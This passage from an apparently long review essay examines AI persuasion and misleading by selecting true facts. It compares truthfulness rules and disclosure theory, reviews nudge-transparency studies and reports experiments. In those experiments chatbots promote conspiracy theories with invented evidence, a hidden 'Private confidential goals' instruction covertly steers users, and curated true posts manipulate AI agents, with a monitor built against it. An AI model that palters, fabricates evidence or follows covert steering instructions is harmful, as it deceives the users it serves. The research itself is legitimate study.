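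The corrective conversation is also less suited to correcting this kind of deception. Its instructions were to find and rebut false claims, and a chatbot that has only paltered will have made few.

### Newer models and the refusals of GPT-5.2

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models all had their usual safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. This table covers the conversations in which the models were told to promote the theory.

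| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Three of the models were more persuasive than GPT-4o had been, whether they argued for a theory or against it. When arguing against one, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude raised belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, though the share of its claims that were false was about half as large as theirs. This is further evidence that lying isn't what makes a chatbot persuasive.

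GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory it was supposed to promote in 62.5% of the conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Costello and colleagues describe it as refusing almost entirely, which slightly overstates the result, since it still tried to promote the theory in about one conversation in five. Even so, the average participant came away believing the theory less. Safeguards can therefore be more effective than the sentence added in the third experiment, even when the instructions explicitly permit lying. The other three models complied readily, which suggests that developers have to build in such safeguards deliberately.

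Participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Across the four models, arguing against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it had much less effect. Claude and Grok increased that share by between 8 and 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no detectable change. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong could harm their reputation. A system that tries to influence a decision may therefore need to change a belief considerably before the decision changes, at least when other people can see the decision.

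### Better reviews for the misleading chatbot

In the first experiment, participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories more highly than the one that debunked them. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84, and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, and rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading kind. The second experiment produced similar ratings.

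Costello and colleagues offer two plausible reasons why participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories. An argument for a conspiracy theory contains more surprises, especially if the chatbot has made some of them up. Participants had also chosen theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot that argued against them was questioning their judgement. One sentence in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments gives higher ratings to the debunking chatbot instead. This conflicts with the abstract and with the figures for the first two experiments, and may be a mistake.

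If the earlier figures are right, a developer who relies on user feedback has a reason to prefer the worse chatbot. In contrast, Li and Yin's invented weights only matched the real ones.

### When the facts favour neither side

Conspiracy theories are an unusually favourable case for an instruction to be truthful. Most of them are false, so the instruction rules out arguments for them but hardly any against them. Many other questions on which people want to influence each other, such as whether to raise a tax or accept a treatment with serious side effects, depend partly on values, and plenty of true facts support each answer.

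Both reasons the instruction worked would then apply much less. Presenting accurate facts in favour of a tax is unlikely to lead a model to oppose it, and the model can make a strong case without inventing anything. The same applies to GPT-5.2's refusals if they depend on the model recognising that a theory is false.

Experiments on politics support this expectation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which language models argued for assigned positions with 76,977 British adults, on 707 political issues chosen for balance. One of these seems to be the experiment that Simon describes. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared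 with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive.

If lies add so little on these issues, forbidding them should make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, whichever side it argues. It could still move people several points towards whatever position its operator chose.

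Some evidence points the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Perhaps a model that tries to produce 25 claims in one conversation starts to run out of true ones. Telling it to be accurate might then reduce the number of claims it makes and make it somewhat less persuasive. But the reduction would probably be similar for both sides of an issue, so the better-supported answer wouldn't gain much of an advantage. Repeating the third conspiracy experiment with these 707 issues would test this.

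One method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested is fully belief-targeted. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and led them to make more factual claims. It helped much less with commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less, which left the system less to choose from. An instruction to be accurate would change the candidate replies, but the system would still send the one it predicted would change the user's opinion most.

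## Which truthfulness rules prevent misleading by selection

Telling a chatbot to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but it could still mislead people by choosing which true things to say. A truthfulness rule can also cover how a system makes that choice. The table applies five such rules, roughly from weakest to strongest, to the patient who thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of helping. Fact A triples the odds that it helps, B doubles them, and C and D each halve them. The screen has room for only two facts, and all four together imply a 60% chance.

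| Rule | What it requires | Pairs it allows | Patient's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Every statement is true | All six | 20% to 86% |
| Faithfulness | The explanation reports what produced the system's estimate | All six, or only pairs with A if the rule demands the weightiest facts | 20% to 86%, or 60% to 86% |
| Both sides | At least one fact for the treatment and one against | A or B with C or D | 50% or 60% |
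| Predicted belief | The forecast is no further from the system's own full-evidence estimate than the patient's belief was before | A or B with C or D | 50% or 60% |
| Disclosure | The system says how it selected the facts and makes the rest available | All six | Depends on what she does with the notice |

Only the both-sides and predicted-belief rules exclude A and B, the pair that brings the patient's belief to 86%. They work here partly because the example is simple, and cases where each one fails are easy to construct.

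### Why a misleading selection isn't a lie

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose standards for what AI systems may say. They define an AI's lie as a false statement that is strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. The definition doesn't require beliefs or intentions, so it suits software that ranks candidates by a formula. But it covers only false statements, so a system that shows A and B to win acceptance isn't lying, even though it selects as strategically as a liar does.

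They also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An honest system never asserts anything it doesn't believe, while a truthful one mostly avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Since nobody always knows what is true, they would prohibit negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be truthful in a broader sense, which includes not using true statements to mislead. They base their standard on the narrow sense because the broad one is too vague for developers to follow or institutions to judge. Narrow truthfulness does not depend on why a system made a statement or how any particular listener reacts, and it almost never requires a system to volunteer information. A system that chooses explanations by their predicted effect on beliefs can therefore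 meet the narrow standard and still mislead through what it leaves out.

### How well true statements deceive

Negotiation experiments show how much a deceiver can gain while telling the truth. In one experiment from *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), 80 students played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer played by a trained assistant. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether it planned a commercial development this time.

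Every buyer did plan one. Some admitted it, some lied, and others paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated once sellers knew the plan (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
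| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The palter misled sellers almost as much as the lie did, and it lowered their price by about $7 million compared with telling the truth. None of the differences between paltering and lying was statistically significant.

Before the sellers learned the buyer's real plan, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their willingness to negotiate with the same person again fell by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had paltered or lied. With fewer than 30 sellers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But in an online version, 155 people rated how unethical the answer was on a seven-point scale, and gave the palter and the lie similar scores of 4.3 and 4.6.

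People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge their own honesty more kindly than the people they mislead do. In an online negotiation experiment, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they dealt with rated it at 2.8 after learning the facts. In another experiment, people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. In a group that could either tell the truth or lie, 55% lied. In a separate group that could either tell the truth or palter, 71% paltered, even though paltering gave them only a 60% chance of a sale and lying gave the first group 80%.

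If developers think like these sellers, they will think it is enough to require that every statement be true, and users who discover the selection will disagree. This is only a guess, because nobody in the experiments was judging software.

Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paper, was later accused of falsifying data in other work. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors say she helped only with a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. She therefore doesn't appear to have collected the data for the negotiation experiments.

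### Asking what is missing

A truth rule can protect users better if they ask a truthful system about its own earlier statements, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. For example, a user could ask whether a trusted third party would judge a statement misleading. A patient who has seen A and B could ask, "Would the facts you left out lower my estimate?" If they would, the system may decline to answer, but the rule forbids it to say no.

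The question has to require a yes-or-no answer, because the land buyers were also asked a direct question and evaded it with a true answer. The patient also has to think to ask it. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who asked no direct question never heard about the fault.

### Faithful to the system, wrong about the treatment

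Suppose the system reaches its estimate of 60% by multiplying the odds by a factor for each of the four facts. All four are then real reasons for the estimate, so a loose faithfulness rule allows any pair. A stricter rule could require the facts that changed the estimate most. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, A contributes +1.10, B +0.69, and C and D −0.69 each. The system would have to show A, but the other three facts tie for second, so a system selecting for acceptance could still pick B.

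A faithful explanation also describes the system's reasoning, which may be wrong about the treatment. If the system had no information about C and D, its estimate would be 86%, and A and B would fully explain it. The patient would understand the system's reasoning perfectly but still be far too confident in the treatment.

Faithfulness does little to prevent misleading selections of genuine reasons, but it does exclude other kinds of misleading explanation. It would have ruled out the weights that Li and Yin altered and the sentences that GPT-4V wrote for X-Selector, because neither showed how the AI had reached its output.

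### One fact from each side

Under the both-sides rule, a company that wants acceptance cannot do better than to present A with either C or D. This leaves the patient at 60%, exactly what the evidence supports.

This depends on the opposing facts being strong. Suppose there is also a fact E, a small trial that lowers the odds by only 5%. Presenting A and E satisfies the rule and gives odds of 2.85 to 1, or 74%, although all five facts together support only 59%. The company could do this without inventing anything, by searching until it found a weak enough opposing fact.

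The rule can also do harm when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose nine independent facts each halve the odds of a claim and a tenth doubles them. Someone who started at 50% and saw all ten would give the claim a 0.4% chance of being true, but if she saw only one fact from each side, she would stay at 50%. The rule would make most conspiracy theories seem more likely than the full evidence suggests.

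A designer could require the information shown to a patient to reflect the balance of the evidence. To follow this rule, the system needs an estimate of what all the evidence supports. It can then compare that estimate directly with what it predicts the patient will believe.

### Limiting the predicted belief

The patient starts at 50%, 10 points below the system's estimate of 60%. The predicted-belief rule therefore lets the system show anything that it expects to leave her between 50% and 70%. The system can't show A and B together, because they would leave her at 86%. It can show B and C together, although they would leave her at 50%, where she started.

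This is the most promising of the five rules because it is the only one that directly limits how a selection affects someone's belief. Its weakness is that it relies on two figures that the system itself supplies.

One problem is that the forecast can be wrong. If the patient ignores fact A and the user model doesn't predict this, the rule permits A and C, which mislead her by lowering her belief to 33%, and forbids A and B, which would have helped her by raising it to 67%.

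The other is the full-evidence estimate. If a hospital's staff sincerely consider C and D worthless, they will build a system whose estimate is 86%, and A and B will match it perfectly. An insincere company subject to the predicted-belief rule would have a reason to exploit this by raising its system's estimate until it matched the target. Evans and colleagues describe a similar loophole in honesty rules, called strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for a false statement but lets it say only what it believes, the system may come to believe the falsehood.

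An outside body could supply the estimate instead. Evans and colleagues propose institutions that would judge whether AI statements are true, but they warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

The rule also allows the most leeway with the people who are most mistaken. A patient who starts at 20% is 40 points below the system's estimate, so the system may leave her anywhere between 20% and 100%. If she heard only A and B, she would reach the system's estimate of exactly 60% without knowing the evidence against the treatment. If she later heard about C and D, she would fall to 27%.

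### A better belief and a worse choice

Even a selection that makes a belief more accurate can leave someone worse off. Suppose a woman is choosing between two options. She expects the first to return 1 and the second to return 2, but the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she picks the second.

An adviser now shows her genuine past results for the second option only. If each result counts as much as her original opinion, then after n results averaging 2/3 her estimate is

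> (2 + n × 2/3) / (1 + n)

After four results, her estimate of the second option is 0.93, which is only 0.27 too high, whereas before it was 1.33 too high. But she still expects 1 from the first option, so she switches to it and gets 1/2 on average instead of 2/3. An adviser who knew her expectations could have planned this without telling her anything false.

If she can choose repeatedly, the damage may be brief. One typical result from the first option would lower her estimate of it to 0.75, and she would switch back. But a patient choosing between two operations usually can't try one and then switch.

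The selection satisfies the predicted-belief rule if the system checks only her belief about the second option. It would still pass if the system checked both beliefs, because her belief about the first is no less accurate than before. The system would also have to check her choice, and reject any selection it predicts will lead her to an option it rates worse than the one she would otherwise have picked.

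If the system checked only choices, it would have the same problem as X-Selector, which could lead a trader to a good trade for a bad reason. The system would therefore need to check both beliefs and choices, and to judge the choices by the user's own values.

### What a sceptical listener can work out

The disclosure rule lets the system show A and B if it reveals how it chose them and makes C and D available. Whether this protects the patient depends on how she responds. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens when the listener is as suspicious as possible.

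In Milgrom's version, from *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. He may conceal any of the data or describe it vaguely, but he can't say anything false. Milgrom shows that if the buyer understands the salesman's motives and can tell when he is withholding something, he will reveal everything that matters to her.

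For example, suppose each product has a quality from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and its seller either proves that quality or stays silent.

1. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will prove it.
2. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 will prove it too.
3. Silence now means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also speak up.
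4. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from speaking, so buyers know what silence means.

In Milgrom's general proof, a salesman never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so his reports can't leave her with too high an opinion on average. Both can be true only if every report leads her to the same opinion as full disclosure.

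If the patient knows that the system has left out two facts and that no fact can do worse than halve the odds, she can assume that each one halves them. She divides the odds of 6 to 1 by four and gets 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which in this example is exactly right even though she hasn't read C or D. A company that expected her to do this would gain nothing by leaving out C and D.

### Why users rarely force full disclosure

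Few users can reason like this. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), the result assumes, among other things, that the informed party always has the information, that everyone knows this, and that disclosing it costs nothing. A patient who sees nothing about long-term side effects can't tell whether the system is hiding a bad result or nobody has done the trial. A language model may not even have a fixed list of things it could have said.

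Screen space and attention are also limited. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only k of a larger number of data points, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. With k = 2, those would be A and B. The buyer assumes that whatever he left out is no better than the worst item he reported, so he doesn't fool her on average. But the patient would learn only that each missing fact is no more favourable than B. The full evidence would support 96% if both missing facts were as favourable as B, but 60% if both halved the odds.

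Milgrom acknowledges that his main result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check both the product data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know." An auditor with access to the candidate set could check such a statement from a belief-targeted system, but an ordinary user can't.

People also aren't suspicious enough of omissions. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied this with a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were too trusting about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' expectations about the receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld, so they were in effect using good user models to decide what to hide.

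People rarely get repeated feedback in many settings where explanations matter. Someone who uses a shopping assistant every week may learn what it tends to leave out, but a patient who accepts one treatment will probably never find out whether 60% or 86% was the better estimate.

### When everyone has the data

People can be misled about what the facts mean even when all the facts are available to them. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who can't hide or change the data and supplies only an interpretation. The listener adopts it if the data are more likely under it than under the interpretation she already has.

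In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. Before seeing this record, she considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In truth, one success rate applies to all five startups, which makes her forecast (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur suggests that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. If she accepts this, her forecast is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

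The false interpretation also fits the record better. The chance of this exact sequence is 8.3% if the success rate changed after the second startup, compared with 1.7% if it stayed the same. An investor who prefers the better fit will choose the false interpretation even if someone has told her the true one.

Several of the rules don't prevent this, because the record is accurate, it shows both failures and successes, and there are no further data to disclose. The truth rule should exclude the claim that the first two startups don't matter, but a fact-checker would find that the claim fits the record five times as well as the truth does. The predicted-belief rule does exclude it if the system's own estimate is 57%, because 80% is much further from 57% than the investor's starting 50% was.

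The same could happen with the treatment if a hospital put all four facts on the screen and added that C and D come from older trials that no longer apply. A patient who believed this would arrive at 86% again.

### Limits on what an interpretation can do

Persuaders of this kind can't make people believe just anything. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe Pat, who thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good and will invest in one only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. A broker shows him a fund with high past returns. Pat assumes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have such returns. He therefore expects 35% of all funds to have them and puts the chance that this one is good at 43%, which is too low for him to invest.

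The broker might claim that all good funds and no bad ones have high returns. Only 20% of funds would then have high returns, compared with 35% on Pat's own view. This makes the fund's record more surprising, so Pat rejects the claim. But if the broker says that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns, the total is again 35%. This claim fits the record as well as Pat's own view does, and it raises the chance that the fund is good to 57%, so Pat invests.

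An interpretation that explains the data well can't move beliefs very far. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that this limit is weakest when the data are noisy, as in financial markets, because the true interpretation then fits poorly and a false one can easily fit better. More data can make misleading easier, because a longer record gives an entrepreneur more points at which to say that things changed.

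Adding a rival persuader so that people hear both sides doesn't reliably help either. Competition favours interpretations that make the data look unsurprising, and people who find the data unsurprising hardly change their minds. They may keep roughly the same beliefs even when the data should have changed them.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model assumes that listeners can't think of interpretations themselves and don't discount interpretations from biased sources. They relax the second assumption and get broadly similar results. They also find that a persuader does better with private messages tailored to each listener than with one public message, because an interpretation that convinces one person may not convince another. A system with a user model could tailor its messages to each user. Requiring it to give everyone the same explanation would make it less able to persuade, but would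 also prevent a tutor from adapting to each pupil.

Some interpretation is often better than none. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in *Online Appendix*, split the effect of persuasion on the listener into an information component, which is what she would gain by replacing her own interpretation with the true one, and a framing component, which is the effect of then replacing the true one with the persuader's. A patient who can't interpret a test result may gain from a doctor's slanted account, but she would gain more from an accurate one.

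### AI agents misled by true posts

People increasingly ask AI agents to read and summarise the news for them, so a selection of facts may have to convince an agent before it reaches a person. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (November 2026), Hu, He and colleagues tested whether true posts could lead such agents to accept rumours. They used 1,090 rumours from Twitter about six real events, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney.

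GPT-4.1-mini prepared the posts in three roles. As Writer, it chose true material and arranged it to make a rumour seem plausible, without stating the rumour as fact. As Editor, it cut the text into short posts and ordered them. As Director, it rejected anything the source records didn't support and scored how strongly the posts seemed to support the rumour, requiring at least 7 out of 10. The Director enforced a truth rule and acted as a rough user model, so the procedure is very close to belief-targeted explanation.

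In the Sydney case, some posts described hostages at the windows and others mentioned a count of 13 people. The agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post had connected the number to the hostages.

Of the 14 models tested, 12 accepted more than 65% of the rumours overall. On one event, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single prompt handled every step. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones, so the agents' mistake was to treat claims as established without enough evidence in the posts. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, and stronger ones may make this mistake less often.

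Checking by other agents did little to stop rumours from being accepted. When five agents voted, the majority still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model reviewed the posts and all five reports, it accepted 58–70%. The agents had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

### Influence is not the same as support

Hu and colleagues then measured how much each post changed an agent's belief on its own, and removed the strongest post from the full set. This reversed the agent's acceptance in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But in artificial worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, posts that gave valid evidence produced similar patterns. The size of a post's effect on belief therefore isn't enough on its own to tell whether the post gave a misleading hint or a good reason.

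They therefore built a monitor that checks for support, using a model to classify whether each post would establish the claim if accurate or only make it plausible. In their example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals make it plausible that an airport has closed, while a post quoting the official closure notice establishes it. The monitor warns the agent if the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it.

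With the monitor, the agents' decisions about whether to accept claims were 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. Some of that gain may reflect general caution. The researchers also gave agents a new option to answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour. Of the 238 test claims, 158 were rumours, so an agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66%. In the tests with fictional names, agents with the monitor scored between 68% and 77%.

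The monitor also evaluates posts one at a time, so it can miss a conclusion that several posts establish together. It found direct support for only 39% of the true claims, compared with 6% of the rumours. Hu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could prompt a person to check whether the posts jointly support the claim.

A support check is good at catching connections that a reader has filled in, like the one between the count of 13 and the hostages. It is less suited to catching omissions. A and B do support the treatment, and the patient's arithmetic is correct, so the monitor would need the candidate set as well as the screen to discover that C and D are missing.

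## What happens when people are told they are being steered

Leaving out facts C and D would seem less objectionable if the patient were told on screen that the system had picked A and B to win their acceptance. Most people want such a notice, judging by how participants reacted when Yang, Kagawa and Baba revealed that they had altered the explanations. But people who want a notice may not be able to use it. None of the systems described so far disclosed its target, so the best evidence on the effects of a notice comes from research on nudges.

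In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark". In 2011 a House of Lords committee thought telling people about a nudge directly was the most ethical course, but it settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because full openness might make nudges less effective. If Bovens and the committee were right, designers would have to give up either openness or much of their influence.

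### Defaults that come with a warning

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this on defaults, the options that take effect unless someone changes them. Their participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average. Each filled in an imaginary advance directive, a form on which people state what care they want if they become too ill to decide. The form covered five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube. Participants could accept each one, decline it in favour of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else. Some forms came with "accept" already ticked and others with "decline".

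Some people learned about the pre-ticked answers before they started, and others only after they had finished. The notice said that the researchers had split participants into two groups with opposite defaults, and explained how to change an answer. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort ticked on first form | Treatment ticked on first form | Gap |
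|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, warned before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues rightly emphasise that the default still worked when people were warned about it. But its effect was more than two-fifths smaller among those people, so the warning may have given them some protection.

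The results from the second form are more surprising. People knew by then that the ticks on the first form had been arbitrary, and they had to enter every answer afresh, so sticking with the default saved them no effort. Their answers still differed by 8 to 11 points depending on which defaults they had seen on the first form. The researchers suggest that the default may have changed how people thought about the treatments, or that people wanted to be consistent or didn't bother to reconsider.

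These were imaginary decisions. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, used real money. They gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and asked how much they would give to a climate fund, which used the gifts to buy up and retire European carbon permits. Most students saw a button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount. Bruns (2019), in *Environmental Policy*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports these averages:

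| What students saw | Students | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | €1.82 |
| €8 default | 171 | €2.95 |
| Default, with a notice that it might influence them | 162 | €3.04 |
| Default, with a notice that it was meant to encourage higher gifts | 39 | €2.92 |
| Default, with both notices | 41 | €2.85 |

The notices made no significant difference. They didn't make students angrier about the default or more likely to see it as a threat to their freedom, and students who generally dislike being told what to do reacted much like the others.

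Even so, the experiment could have missed a fairly large loss. Judging by the spread of the gifts, the notice about influence might have raised the average gift by as much as €0.73 or lowered it by as much as €0.55, and a loss of €0.55 would be about half of what the default added. After Bruns and colleagues had tested the first 214 students, the notice seemed to lower the average gift from €3.24 to €2.49, but the difference disappeared when they added more students.

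Other studies mostly agree. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, in *‘Fear of the Light’?*, combined 19 studies and found that disclosed nudges worked as well as undisclosed ones. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments and found few exceptions. In one exception, a notice reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

### Following a nudge and agreeing to it

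These results might be read as a kind of consent. *To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) argues that if people keep following a nudge when they know it is there and how it works, this signals that they don't object to the choice.

The advance directives are a problem for this argument. The researchers assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have wanted much the same care. Yet even after a warning, one group chose comfort about 10 percentage points more often than the other. If following the default showed agreement, similar people would agree to have dialysis or to go without it depending on which box someone else had ticked. More likely, many people had no settled view on dialysis. However, more than three-quarters chose comfort over a longer life when asked about their general preference, whichever box was already ticked.

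Consent also requires people to understand what they have been told, and often they don't. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the notice. In another pair of studies, about a third of people noticed the ticked option without a notice, and almost 60% did with one. If a notice makes an additional quarter of participants aware of a nudge, the nudge could stop working on that entire quarter and lose only about a quarter of its overall effect, which many experiments would be too small to detect.

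The experimental setting may also encourage compliance. In many of these experiments the nudge favoured the researchers, for instance by getting people to answer extra survey questions without pay. Participants on paid survey sites depend on researchers to approve their work, so a notice that makes the researchers' wishes clearer may sound like an instruction. Michaelsen describes one study in which the notice had a larger effect than the default it disclosed.

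People may also comply because they can't do otherwise. Bruns cites a 1996 study by Wilson and colleagues of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The drift occurred even after a warning, so knowing about an influence of this kind doesn't necessarily give people control over it.

The experiments do establish that designers can't use effectiveness as a general excuse for secrecy. Fukuchi and Yamada, for example, could have announced the target of their Nudge-XAI systems and measured what happened. The results are less helpful for predicting how users would react to such an announcement. A default leaves every option in view, so a notice about it reveals little that a careful person couldn't already see. But if the patient is told that the system has left out C and D, she learns that evidence is missing, which gives her a reason to change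 her estimate.

### How strong nudges are in the first place

Whether disclosure weakens nudges matters less if nudges hardly work anyway. For the best-known estimate, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, as Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) recounts. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the middle of a group to above about 67% of it.

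Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the average effect in published studies too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this and found an average effect size of 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

Their title makes a stronger claim than their analysis supports. For nudges overall, the data were about equally likely with or without an average effect in the first calculation, and about three times as likely with one in the second. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, the corrected estimates were 0.12 and 0.23, and the evidence was again inconclusive or slightly in favour of an effect. Nudges that change the information people see are the most similar to a selected explanation. Their corrected average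 was zero, and the evidence against an effect was strongest for them.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem by obtaining all the trials run by two large American nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The 1.4-point increase is small but clearly above zero, and a reminder letter that achieves it may cost almost nothing.

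Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging the effects of such different nudges gives a meaningless number. Maier and colleagues found that effects varied within nearly every category of nudge, so some nudges may work well even in categories where the average effect is zero.

This variation matters a great deal for a system with a user model. Suppose a message moves half of its readers 5 points towards the target and the other half 5 points away, so its average effect is zero. A system that could predict each reader's reaction would show the message only to the first half and move them all towards the target. A low average effect for fixed nudges is therefore only weak evidence that nudges chosen for each person would also have little effect.

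### Warnings and two-sided arguments

A warning seems to help people resist arguments more than it helps them resist defaults, which work largely without argument. In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn reviewed experiments on forewarning and found that people who knew a persuasive message was coming generally resisted it more than people who didn't. A warning gives them a chance to think of objections.

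Some notices may discourage people from objecting, though. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view, but some participants believed they were talking to another human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought its position was fixed in advance, so participants apparently saw little point in arguing with it. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI could therefore make a chatbot more persuasive.

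Presenting both sides, which looks like another safeguard, can also be a technique of persuasion. In a 1999 review, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised an opposing argument and rebutted it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that mentioned the opposing argument without rebutting it were generally less persuasive. A company that wants patients to accept the treatment might therefore show them a weak fact against it with a rebuttal, even if no rule required this, and the patients would probably consider the screen fair.

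Balancing what a chatbot actually says changes its effect on people's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot in a pilot for their larger field experiment (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably, and for others, to weigh its pros and cons. The favourable version left people 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media than the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later.

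### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested hidden influence under conditions close to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

For one group, the researchers added an instruction headed "Private confidential goals". It told the chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. If a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes, the chatbot was told to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. After eight weeks, one of these groups had a conversation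 with a chatbot that openly challenged their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| | Hidden argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
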